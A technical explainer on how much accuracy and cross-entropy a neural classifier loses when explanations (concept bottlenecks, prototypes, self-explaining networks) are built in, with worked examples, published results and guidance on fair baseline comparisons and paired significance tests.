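# The accuracy cost of building explanations into a neural classifier

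## Built-in explanations and why they can cost accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a bird species, or a loan application to "will repay" or "will default". A neural classifier works in two stages. First, a large network called the backbone turns the input into a list of numbers called features. Then a few more layers turn the features into a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Developers usually reuse a backbone already trained on a large body of images or text. Millions of weights contribute to the prediction, and a user cannot tell from it why the classifier assigned the photograph to one species rather than another.

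A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that examines a finished classifier and produces, for instance, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. A built-in explanation is part of the prediction itself. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) calls networks with built-in explanations intrinsic, and points out that their training can optimise performance and the quality of the explanation together. The layers and loss terms added to produce the explanation make up the explanation module, and the network without them is the uninterpretable baseline. Any drop in accuracy is measured against this baseline, so a weak baseline makes the drop look smaller.

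Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right. The accuracy gap is the baseline's accuracy minus that of the explained classifier, in percentage points. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.105 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a confident mistake that leaves the correct class 0.01 gives 4.6. Loss therefore rises when the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class, even if every prediction stays the same.

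A post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Its weakness is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that an explanation that matched a classifier perfectly would be the classifier itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, wrote that explanations built in at design or training time are more faithful, but that the constraints that produce them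 may harm accuracy.

Designers can build explanations into a classifier in several ways. Additive classifiers give each feature its own score for a class and sum the scores. Concept classifiers first score properties that a person can name, such as "red wing", and predict the class from those scores. Prototype classifiers compare parts of the input with learned reference patterns, usually tied to training images, and weigh the similarities to predict the class. In input selection, one network selects part of the input, such as three sentences of a review, and another classifies the input using only that part. Whole-network constraints restrict every layer to a form that shows how much each pixel or word contributed. Other networks generate a sentence of justification along with the class.

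### Three sources of a gap

Interpretability has no agreed definition, which makes its effect on accuracy hard to analyse. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gets around this by modelling the requirement that a classifier be interpretable. Let H be the set of all classifiers that training could return, for example every setting of a given network's weights, and let H_I be the subset that somebody judges interpretable. Requiring interpretability restricts the search to H_I. The best classifier in H_I may be as accurate as the best in H, but it can't be more accurate, because it also belongs to H.

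How much accuracy a classifier loses by having explanations built in depends on what its restricted form can express. For example, an additive classifier with two yes/no features computes the score F(x1, x2) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of the two features is present. Then F(1,0) and F(0,1) must be positive, while F(0,0) and F(1,1) must not be. But F(1,0) + F(0,1) equals F(0,0) + F(1,1) for any f1 and f2, so these conditions can't all hold. More data or longer training doesn't help, but an ordinary network with one hidden layer can represent the rule.

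A gap can also open when the explained network is perfectly able to express the best rule. Many explanation modules add a term to the training loss, such as a penalty for wrong concept scores, and training then minimises

L_pred + λ · L_expl,

where L_pred is the prediction loss, L_expl the explanation loss and λ the weight that the builder gives to it. Let θ0 be the weights that minimise the prediction loss alone and θ1 the weights that minimise the sum. By definition θ1 has a prediction loss at least as high as θ0. It also has a sum at least as low, and rearranging that inequality gives

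L_pred(θ1) − L_pred(θ0) ≤ λ · [L_expl(θ0) − L_expl(θ1)].

Training loss thus rises by at most λ times the improvement in the explanation, and it doesn't rise at all if one set of weights minimises both terms. The trade-off is easiest to see in Rudin's rule-based models, which minimise the share of misclassified training examples plus λ times the number of logical conditions. Setting λ = 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the rule one condition shorter.

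Building in explanations may also make training harder. Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook example about rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D) or E", in which at least one of three groups of conditions must hold. Even when some such rule fits the data perfectly, no learning procedure that must output a rule of this form runs in reasonable (polynomial) time, unless two classes of computational problems that theorists believe to be different are the same. A learner can avoid this difficulty if it may instead output a list of "this or this or this" clauses, all of which must hold. Any rule of the original form can be rewritten this way, and a list that fits the data can be found quickly. But n yes/no variables give (2n)³ candidate clauses, or 8,000 for ten variables, so the list may be too long for anyone to read. The readable rule is just as accurate but too hard to find. The evidence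 for neural classifiers is more anecdotal. Rudin reports that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones because they don't yet have the tricks developed for ordinary networks over years of practice.

Measuring the accuracy gap gives its total size but not its causes. Rudin notes that when a logical model performs poorly, it is difficult to tell whether the search failed or the constraint was too tight. Neural networks do allow some rough checks. If the gap shrinks as λ goes down, the loss terms were competing. If it shrinks with a better starting point or a longer schedule, training was the cause. A gap that remains after both changes probably reflects limits on what the module can express. The λ check is imperfect because, with very little weight on the explanation loss, a score labelled "red wing" may no longer represent red wings.

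### How a constraint can raise test accuracy

This does not mean that test accuracy must fall. Dziugaite and colleagues split a learned classifier's test error into three parts: the lowest training error available in the set of classifiers, the amount by which training misses it, and the generalisation error, which is the difference between test and training error. Restricting the set cannot lower the first part, but it can lower the generalisation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit quirks of the training sample, such as a mislabelled photograph or a background that happens to appear with one species. If the generalisation error falls by more than the training error rises, the constrained classifier does better on new inputs.

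Whether this happens depends largely on how much data there is. The standard measure of the capacity of a set of two-class classifiers is its VC dimension, the size of the largest collection of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. For m training examples, the worst-case generalisation error shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to m. When m is far larger than the capacity of the full set of classifiers, the unconstrained classifier hardly overfits, so a constraint has little overfitting to reduce and any effect it has on accuracy is likely to be a loss. With moderate data, the constraint may raise or lower accuracy.

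Dziugaite and colleagues note that when the full set contains a nearly perfect classifier, its generalisation error can shrink in proportion to capacity divided by the number of training examples, rather than the square root of that ratio. For example, a full set with a capacity of 100 and 10,000 training examples would then have a generalisation error of the order of 100/10,000 = 0.01, ignoring constants. An interpretable subset with a capacity of 25 and the same number of examples, but no nearly perfect classifier, would have a larger error, of the order of √(25/10,000) = 0.05. The argument that a constraint helps is therefore weakest where the baseline is already close to perfect.

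Some evidence suggests a benefit in concept classifiers. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the amount of information that passes from the input to the concept scores. A version of the penalty that controls this amount explicitly gave better concept and class accuracy than one that replaces it with ordinary cross-entropy terms. Both models are constrained, so the comparison does not show that either beats an uninterpretable baseline.

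Accuracy can also rise for reasons other than reduced overfitting. The subset argument assumes that the explanation module only restricts what the classifier can learn, but real modules often add layers, or give the classifier concept labels to learn from that the baseline never saw. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms on the same fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came when analysts used interpretable models to find errors in the data, then reprocessed it. A benchmark with a fixed training set doesn't measure this advantage of interpretable models.

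### The least that a strict bottleneck can cost

A built-in explanation C, such as a set of concept values, is a strict bottleneck if the network computes C from the input X and its final layers predict the class Y from C alone. For a strict bottleneck, the unavoidable part of the accuracy loss has an exact formula.

A classifier that takes a variable V and outputs class probabilities q(y|V) has an expected cross-entropy loss equal to the conditional entropy H(Y|V) plus the average divergence between q and the true probabilities p(y|V). H(Y|V) measures the uncertainty about the class that remains once V is known. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the lowest attainable loss is H(Y|V). *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) states this result for a predictor that takes the full input. The lowest attainable loss is therefore H(Y|X) for a classifier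 that uses the input X and H(Y|C) for one that uses only the explanation C. A strict bottleneck's loss exceeds the lowest loss attainable from the input by at least H(Y|C) − H(Y|X).

Since the network computes C from X alone, someone who already has X learns nothing further about the class from C. In symbols, H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C). Substituting this gives

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(X;Y|C).

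The last expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the input adds about the class once the explanation is known. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) uses the same kind of identity to express the loss from not knowing a model's true parameters. Conditional mutual information is never negative, as *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) notes in a related derivation, so even with unlimited data and perfect training, a strict bottleneck can at best match a classifier without one.

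For example, if four bird species are equally common and the species can always be identified from a good photograph, then H(Y|X) = 0 and the best accuracy from the image is 100%. The builder chooses two yes/no concepts.

| Species | Red wing | Hooked bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 | no | no |

Half of all photographs show species 1 or 2, which the concepts identify correctly. The other half show species 3 or 4, which have the same concept values in the bottleneck, so the classifier can do no better than give each a probability of one half. Accuracy is then ½ · 100% + ½ · 50% = 75%, and the lowest attainable loss rises from zero to ½ · 0 + ½ · ln 2 = 0.347 nats. A larger backbone would not improve either figure, because the concept values are already correct.

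Adding a third concept, "striped breast", which species 3 has and species 4 lacks, gives every species its own pattern. H(Y|C) falls to zero, which eliminates both the 25-percentage-point drop in accuracy and the 0.347-nat penalty. The improvement comes from telling species 3 and 4 apart, not from having more concepts. Two yes/no concepts allow four patterns, enough for four species, but the original pair left one pattern unused and gave another to two species. A third concept that species 3 and 4 shared would not have helped.

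Real concept sets tend to resemble the pair more than the triple. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that in most real settings the concepts do not fully determine the class, so the chosen concept set limits how far any method can ease the trade-off. A network can get around this limit by giving species 3 a red-wing score of 0.1 and species 4 a score of 0.2, but the scores then carry information about the class that their label does not convey. This is called leakage.

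There is no equally simple identity for accuracy. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) generalises an earlier bound for loss functions that have a maximum value. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the earlier bound implies that a strict bottleneck lowers the best attainable accuracy by at most √(I(X;Y|C)/2). In the bird example, this limit is 41.6 percentage points, while the true drop is 25. The bound is also loose for small values, since an information loss of 0.02 nats still allows a drop in accuracy of up to 10 points.

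Loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, a task might have two classes and two equally common kinds of image, with the first class having a probability of 0.9 for one kind and 0.6 for the other. Always answering with the first class is optimal and gives 75% accuracy. An explanation that merges the two kinds leaves a single probability of 0.75 for the first class. Accuracy stays at 75%, but the lowest attainable loss rises from 0.499 to 0.562 nats. A classifier that "loses no accuracy" may therefore still lose information.

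The formula compares the best possible rules, which trained networks do not reach. A baseline that overfits badly may have a loss far above H(Y|X), so the measured gap can be smaller than I(X;Y|C), or even negative. The gap can also be larger than I(X;Y|C). For example, if the class depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is present, the concepts determine the class and the formula gives zero, but a linear final layer cannot compute the rule.

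### The dispute over a general trade-off

Surveys of explainable AI often include a chart in which accuracy falls as interpretability rises. In Mumuni and Mumuni's version, rule sets, decision trees and linear models are at the interpretable, less accurate end, and deep networks are at the other. They note in the caption that this holds for complex problems and that simple models do well on simpler ones. Rudin objects to an earlier chart of this type, which the US defence research agency DARPA included in a 2016 funding announcement. The curve is not based on data, and its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Even an accurate curve would not show how much adding concepts or prototypes to a network changes its accuracy, because the chart compares families of models and the network stays within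 one family.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her argument rests on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best. Because data are finite, many different models may fit them almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains functions that simpler functions approximate closely, and so it probably contains an interpretable model. Rudin is right to hedge each step ("probably", "I suspect"), because the size of the set for a given problem is an empirical question. She makes the claim most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, such as the data in a spreadsheet. The evidence for such data is mostly favorable. In a study of nearly 100 benchmark datasets, which the researchers summarized in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, a more explainable model lost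 no accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets and presumably lost some on the rest.

Rudin's evidence for neural classifiers is the prototype network, which she describes as approximately as accurate as the network it came from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that she co-wrote, concludes that such networks lie inside the Rashomon set. The set contains any model whose accuracy gap is within a chosen tolerance, so a network with a gap of two points is in it if the tolerance is three and outside it if the tolerance is one. Membership therefore shows only that the gap is below a threshold, and a builder still has to measure the gap. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which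 restates the Rashomon argument, allows that in some cases there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

Rudin's argument establishes that nobody may assume an accuracy gap in advance, but it does not show that a particular prototype layer or concept set will yield an accurate model. In the bird example, the set of two concepts provably cannot. An accurate interpretable model exists there, but it uses three concepts, so a builder who has limited the model to the first two will not find it.

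Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that requiring a classifier to be interpretable can reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged or improve it, because the restriction raises one part of the error and may lower another. Reports of all three outcomes therefore do not contradict one another. Their analysis covers two-class problems and assumes that the set of interpretable classifiers is fixed independently of the training sample. Neural explanation modules may not satisfy the second assumption. For example, a prototype network takes its prototypes from the training images, and whether its explanations make sense may depend on which images it took. Dziugaite and colleagues list dependence on the training sample as an open problem. The analysis refutes both the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy and the claim that it never does, but it does not predict the size of any particular gap.

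Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, and the other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They compared three black-box models, all ensembles of decision trees, with four interpretable ones. The best model of each type differed by about one percentage point of accuracy in both tasks, but the gap on houses depended on the measure. Because the tax office in their scenario can inspect only a quarter of the properties, they also measured what share of the top-scoring quarter were true positives. On this measure the black box led by 85% to 78% on houses, while the two types tied at 77% on students.

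Bell and colleagues then asked 168 people from each field, education and real estate, to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. Performance did not differ significantly between black-box and interpretable models, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who were shown a decision tree picked the feature at its root, whether or not it was the most important, though Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of this task misled some participants. They trained no neural network, so their accuracy figures don't measure how much accuracy a network loses with a concept layer or a prototype layer. Their user study is more relevant to neural classifiers because it shows that a model with a transparent form may still be no easier for users to predict, whereas the falling curve treats transparency and predictability as one property.

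## Measuring the gap in accuracy and loss

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between a network with an explanation module and an uninterpretable baseline, so anything that makes either network more or less accurate changes it. The choice of baseline alone can determine whether the module appears to lower or raise accuracy. To measure the gap, a builder picks a baseline, trains both networks under matched conditions and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

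### Choosing the baseline

The most direct baseline is the same backbone with an ordinary final layer, trained on the same task, because that is the network the builder would otherwise use. Peña Corredor, Lesseur and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography*, used this baseline for a classifier that finds defects in X-ray scans of ceramic aerospace parts. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, and then replaced its final layer with six prototypes, three for defects and three for patches without defects. On 418 test patches, the baseline made 17 errors and the prototype version made 18, a gap of 0.24 percentage points. The comparison favours the prototype version in one respect, because it started from the finished baseline's weights and trained further, while the baseline got no extra training. It also favours the baseline, because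 Peña Corredor and colleagues picked ResNet-50 from five candidates after seeing the networks' test results.

A linear probe is a baseline that takes less compute to train. The builder keeps the backbone's weights fixed and trains a single linear layer on its features. If the explained classifier uses the same frozen features, the gap between it and the probe shows how much class information a linear layer can use but the explanation module doesn't. A concept classifier that matches its probe may still be less accurate than a fully trained network, because the probe doesn't adapt the backbone's weights to the task. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared their concept classifiers, called CBM-Suite, with linear probes.

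Another way to measure the gap is to replace only the explanation module with an ordinary dense layer and keep the rest of the network. Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2020), in *P2ExNet*, did this for a network that classifies time series by comparing stretches of the signal with prototypes. The two networks are about the same size, so this comparison comes closest to testing the effect of the prototypes themselves. However, Mercier and colleagues also removed the decoder, which reconstructs the input from the features. Learning to reconstruct the input may reduce overfitting, so any advantage of P2ExNet could come from the decoder. A baseline with both a dense layer and a decoder would test this.

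Comparing an explained classifier with the best published model shows whether it is competitive, but is a poor way to measure how much accuracy the explanation module loses, because published models use different backbones. With a recent backbone, CBM-Suite reaches 54.64% on the scene-recognition dataset Places365, while an ordinary probe on the older ResNet-50 reaches 47.33%. The difference of about seven points probably comes from the backbone rather than the concept layer.

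A weak baseline can hide a real drop in accuracy. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared its concept classifier with two versions of a standard network, one with a dense final layer and one with a sparse final layer. In the sparse version, each class depends on only 25 to 35 features, just as each class in the concept classifier depends on 25 to 35 concepts.

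| Dataset | Dense baseline (%) | Sparse baseline (%) | Concept classifier (%) | Gap to dense (points) | Gap to sparse (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 | 2.40 | −3.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 | 4.97 | −6.79 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 | 2.39 | 1.65 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 | 4.88 | −5.22 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 | 4.18 | 2.40 |

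Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from a comparison with the sparse baseline that the concept classifier "does not reduce accuracy". Against the dense baseline, it loses accuracy on all five datasets, by 3.8 points on average. The sparse baseline measures only the accuracy lost by naming the features once the final layer is sparse. But the final layer is sparse so that people can read the explanation, so the accuracy lost to sparsity should be counted too. That loss can be large. In *QPM* (2025), the image network Inception-v3 scored 86.1%, 92.6% and 68.7% on three datasets with its ordinary final layer, and 79.2%, 89.3% and 63.4% with a sparse one. On the first dataset, a model that scored five points below the ordinary network would still score almost two points above the sparse version.

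Copying a baseline's accuracy from an earlier paper carries a similar risk, because the earlier authors may have trained it less well. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) retrained the plain networks instead of using the figures an earlier prototype paper had published for them. In the table above, the dense figures for the two CIFAR datasets come from earlier work.

### Matching the two networks

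Both networks need the same training, validation and test images, which rules out many comparisons between papers. The original studies of several prototype networks used half of the images for training and half for testing, whereas *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) used 52.5% for training and 17.5% for validation. It also used the same backbone and pretraining for every model, so its figures are comparable with one another but not with those in the original studies.

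Differences in cropping are easy to overlook when comparing two networks. Many image datasets come with a hand-drawn box around the object, and *ProtoMask* (2025) lists three well-known prototype networks (ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net) whose preprocessing uses the box to cut away the background. *OPAL* (2026) still crops images of birds and dogs for both training and testing, but leaves those of cars, pets and flowers uncropped. If only the explained classifier gets cropped images, it has an advantage unrelated to its explanations. Cropping both networks' images makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold in use, where images don't come with hand-drawn boxes.

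Pretraining can differ even within one paper. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) tested prototype networks with six backbones on uncropped bird photographs. Five backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, and the sixth on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. A fair baseline for the sixth would also need to be pretrained on iNaturalist.

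Willard and colleagues mainly contribute evidence about tuning, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate. They allowed each prototype design 12 days of GPU time per backbone. When they replaced the original ProtoPNet's distance measure with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors, the first settings they tried beat the best tuned model with the old measure on all six backbones. With this one change and systematic tuning, the original design reached state-of-the-art accuracy for prototype networks. They suspect that some gains credited to new designs came from better tuning. Comparisons with baselines may have the same problem, because comparing a carefully tuned module with a baseline on default settings partly measures the tuning. Poor tuning can also inflate a gap. Tapli and colleagues trained their plain concept classifier with the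 settings they used for a version with distillation, and it might have come closer to the probe with its own settings.

If the explanation module adds layers, the baseline should get a similar number of extra weights. Otherwise a gain may be due only to the larger network.

The builder must also decide when in training to compare the networks. *GraphNNK* (2026) describes a classifier for graphs that replaces the final layer with a weighted vote among similar training examples. At the 90th pass through the training data, its accuracy was 82.73%, against 77.86% with the ordinary layer. At the end of training, it was generally less accurate than the ordinary layer. The paper's claim that interpretability need not compromise accuracy therefore depends on when training stops. It is safer to fix a stopping rule in advance, base it only on validation data and apply it to both networks. Picking the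 best result on the test set inflates the reported accuracy, and the inflation grows with the number of models tried. With 20 equally good models and independent errors, the best one will on average score almost two standard errors above its true accuracy.

### Repeated runs and paired tests

Retraining a network from different random starting weights slightly changes its accuracy. Tapli and colleagues trained each model ten times. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their concept classifier three times and report standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.29 points, but they give no spread for the baselines. That omission hardly matters when the gap is four points, though it would if the gap were half a point.

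Repeated training doesn't show how much the result depends on which images are in the test set. With 418 test patches and an accuracy of 96%, the standard error from this source is about one percentage point, four times the gap that Peña Corredor and colleagues measured.

Because both networks classify the same patches, a builder can use a paired test, which is usually more sensitive than comparing two separate confidence intervals. McNemar's test uses only the patches that exactly one network got right, and checks whether one network was right on more of them than chance would explain. In the X-ray study, the baseline made 17 errors and the prototype network made 18, but the kinds of error differed. The baseline missed 5 of the 152 defective patches and raised 12 false alarms, while the prototype network missed 13 and raised 5 false alarms. If the prototype network missed the same 5 defects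 as the baseline and 8 more, the defects missed by only one network split 8 to 0, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance with a probability of 0.008. If the two networks missed entirely different defects, the split is 13 to 5 and the probability is 0.096. The published totals are consistent with both, so a paper needs to report how many items each network alone got wrong.

Part of this difference may come from the threshold above which each network reports a defect, which Peña Corredor and colleagues set at 0.361 for the baseline and 0.511 for the prototype network. The AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random defective patch above a random sound one, doesn't depend on the threshold. It was 0.993 for the baseline and 0.994 for the prototype network, so a lower threshold might catch some of the missed defects but cause more false alarms.

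DeLong's test is the corresponding paired test for the AUROC. *Machine-Learning Assessment of the Predictive Value of Inflammatory Biomarkers for Cognitive Impairment* (2026) used it to check whether an interpretable naive Bayes classifier ranked patients less well than tree ensembles did. The researchers compared the models on identical subsets of the data and applied the test to each repetition. None of the models was a neural network, but the same design would work for one.

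A non-significant difference does not show that the gap is zero. If the two X-ray networks made their errors on entirely different patches, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −2.5 to +3.0 points, so a builder who can tolerate a loss of one point couldn't rule out a larger one. To support a claim of "no loss", the upper end of the interval should lie below a tolerance chosen before the experiment.

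### Comparing losses

The total training losses that software prints for the two networks aren't directly comparable, because the explained network's total also includes its explanation terms. In the X-ray study, cross-entropy has a weight of 0.1 in the prototype network's total, while the term that keeps prototypes near expert-chosen examples has a weight of 2.0. If both networks had a cross-entropy of 0.15 nats, it would add 0.15 to the baseline's total but only 0.015 to the prototype network's. One of the seven terms in P2ExNet's loss has a negative sign, to reward distance from the prototypes of other classes, so the total can fall while the classification gets worse.

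Extracting the cross-entropy term from the total loss may not be enough for a fair comparison. Peña Corredor and colleagues weighted errors on the rarer class more heavily when they trained the prototype network, but describe no such weighting for the baseline. They also tested the version of the prototype network with the lowest total loss on the validation data, which may not be the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

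A valid comparison recomputes cross-entropy from each network's predicted probabilities on the same test items and averages it over those items without extra weights. Cross-entropy depends on both sharpness (how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1) and calibration (how well they match actual frequencies), as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) explains. If a calibrated classifier gives 0.8 to each of 100 predictions, about 80 of them are right.

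Calibration can change the loss a great deal without affecting accuracy. Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant T before the network converts them to probabilities. A value above 1 makes the network less confident and a value below 1 makes it more confident, but the most probable class stays the same. In *h-calibration* (2025), scaling reduced a network's test loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, from 1.69 to 1.09 nats without changing any prediction. That reduction is larger than the 0.347 nats that the two-concept bottleneck lost in the bird example. A raw difference in loss between a baseline and an explained classifier may therefore reflect overconfidence rather than lost information. To separate the two, a builder can fit a temperature for each network on validation data and report the loss before and after scaling.

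In the X-ray study, the two networks needed opposite corrections. The baseline was overconfident, and its T of 1.612 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.95. The prototype network was underconfident, and its T of 0.608 raises a probability of 0.80 to 0.91. After scaling, both had a Brier score of 0.029. This is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was also similar, at 0.024 for the baseline and 0.027 for the prototype network.

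Few papers on built-in explanations report test loss or calibration for both the explainable model and the black box. Tapli and colleagues give only accuracy, as do Mercier and colleagues. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports Brier scores for black-box networks and concept bottlenecks over ten training runs. On chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, the concept bottleneck was worse than the black box at ranking patients (AUROC 0.765 against 0.789), but its probabilities were slightly closer to the outcomes (Brier score 0.427 against 0.444). On a dataset of animal photographs, it was worse on both measures. Results for tabular data are also mixed. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) compares the calibration error of six interpretable classifiers with that of XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. The typical error was 0.040 higher than XGBoost's for two of them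 and 0.004 to 0.012 lower for the other four.

Some papers measure the quality of the probabilities but compare one interpretable model with another, which doesn't show how much is lost by making a network interpretable. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) examined prediction sets, which are lists of classes long enough to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. On ImageNet, at a frequency of 88%, their model clearly improved on QPM, the interpretable model they had derived it from, with sets only 66% as large.

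Torabian and Urner (2024) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* that good calibration cannot replace accuracy either. In the X-ray test set, 36% of patches have defects. A classifier that gave every patch a defect probability of 0.36 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but would find no defects.

### Percentage points, error ratios and averages

Even when both accuracy figures are sound, the size of the gap depends on how one expresses it. Tapli and colleagues used a ResNet-50 backbone for both the probe and the concept classifier without distillation, and averaged over ten runs. ImageNet100 has 100 classes of objects and animals, and Places365 has 365 classes of scenes.

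| Dataset | Linear probe (%) | Plain concept classifier (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.30 | 82.27 | 9.03 | 2.04-fold |
| Places365 | 47.33 | 33.64 | 13.69 | 1.26-fold |

The last column gives the concept classifier's error rate divided by the probe's, which is 17.73/8.70 on ImageNet100 and 66.36/52.67 on Places365. The concept layer lowers accuracy by more percentage points on Places365 but increases errors by a larger factor on ImageNet100. A claim that explanations reduce performance more on harder datasets could therefore be true on one measure and false on the other.

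If every error matters equally, the accuracy gap is the better guide. Per thousand images, the concept classifier makes about 90 more errors than the baseline on ImageNet100 and 137 more on Places365. The error ratio is more relevant when the baseline is already good and the builder cares about how often it fails, since twice as many failures may mean twice as many complaints or manual checks. On hard datasets, the ratio can understate the increase in avoidable errors, because some images may be too ambiguous for any classifier. If 30% of Places365 images were that ambiguous, avoidable errors would rise from 22.67% to 36.36%, which is 1.60-fold instead of 1.26-fold. Reporting both accuracies lets readers calculate either measure.

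Averaging over datasets can completely hide a drop in accuracy. Mercier and colleagues tested P2ExNet on eight time-series datasets and reported an "insignificant performance increase of 0.03%" over the network with a dense layer.

| Dataset | Baseline (%) | P2ExNet (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 99.79 | 93.79 | 6.00 |
| Character | 96.53 | 91.78 | 4.75 |
| PenDigits | 94.29 | 93.95 | 0.34 |
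| FordA | 85.44 | 89.32 | −3.88 |
| 50words | 76.84 | 81.98 | −5.14 |
| Crop | 68.27 | 68.54 | −0.27 |
| Adiac | 63.54 | 60.15 | 3.39 |
| Devices | 55.42 | 62.53 | −7.11 |

The figures in their table actually average to an increase of 0.24 points, which is still close to zero. This mean is small because four losses and four gains almost cancel. Ignoring signs, the two networks differ by 3.9 points on average. If we treat the eight datasets as a sample of possible tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap runs from about −4.3 to +3.8 points. The table gives only one accuracy for each network and dataset, with no spread over runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

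P2ExNet loses accuracy on all three datasets where the baseline exceeds 90%, by 3.7 points on average. It gains an average of 2.6 points on the other five, despite a loss on Adiac. This fits Dziugaite and colleagues' argument that a constraint helps least when the baseline is nearly perfect, although a poorly trained baseline on the harder datasets would produce the same pattern. The average change in accuracy is of little use to someone building an anomaly detector, because on the anomaly detection dataset P2ExNet misclassifies one input in 16, compared with about one in 480 for the baseline.

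## Self-explaining networks and jointly trained interpreters

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the products, so you can see how much each feature contributed to the score. It loses accuracy when the effect of one feature depends on another. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) kept the weighted sum but used a neural network to compute new coefficients for each input. They called this a self-explaining neural network (SENN).

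### The parts of a SENN

In a SENN, a concept encoder h turns the input x into a short list of concept scores, h1(x) to hk(x). A second network, θ, takes the same input and gives each concept a weight for each class. The score for a class is the weighted sum

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ1(x)·h1(x) + … + θk(x)·hk(x),

and the explanation is the list of concept scores with their weights for the predicted class. For example, an image of a handwritten 7 might score 0.9 on a concept for diagonal strokes and 0.2 on a concept for loops. If the weights for the class "7" are 3 and −4, the strokes add 2.7, the loops subtract 0.8, and the class gets a score of 1.9.

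Nobody labels these concepts in advance. During training, a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the concept scores alone, and a reconstruction loss penalises the difference, so the scores have to retain the content of the image. A sparsity term keeps the number of active concepts low. After training, the developer interprets each concept by looking at the training images that score highest on it. For tables with meaningful columns, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola skip the encoder and use the columns themselves as concepts.

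Because the weights change with the input, a SENN can compute rules that an additive classifier cannot, such as "yes when exactly one of two features is present". If the concepts are the features themselves, the weights θ1 = 1 − x2 and θ2 = 1 − x1 give a score of 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Suitable weights exist for any rule. If F(x) is another network's score, the weights θi(x) = F(x)·hi(x)/‖h(x)‖² reproduce it exactly, as long as at least one concept score isn't zero.

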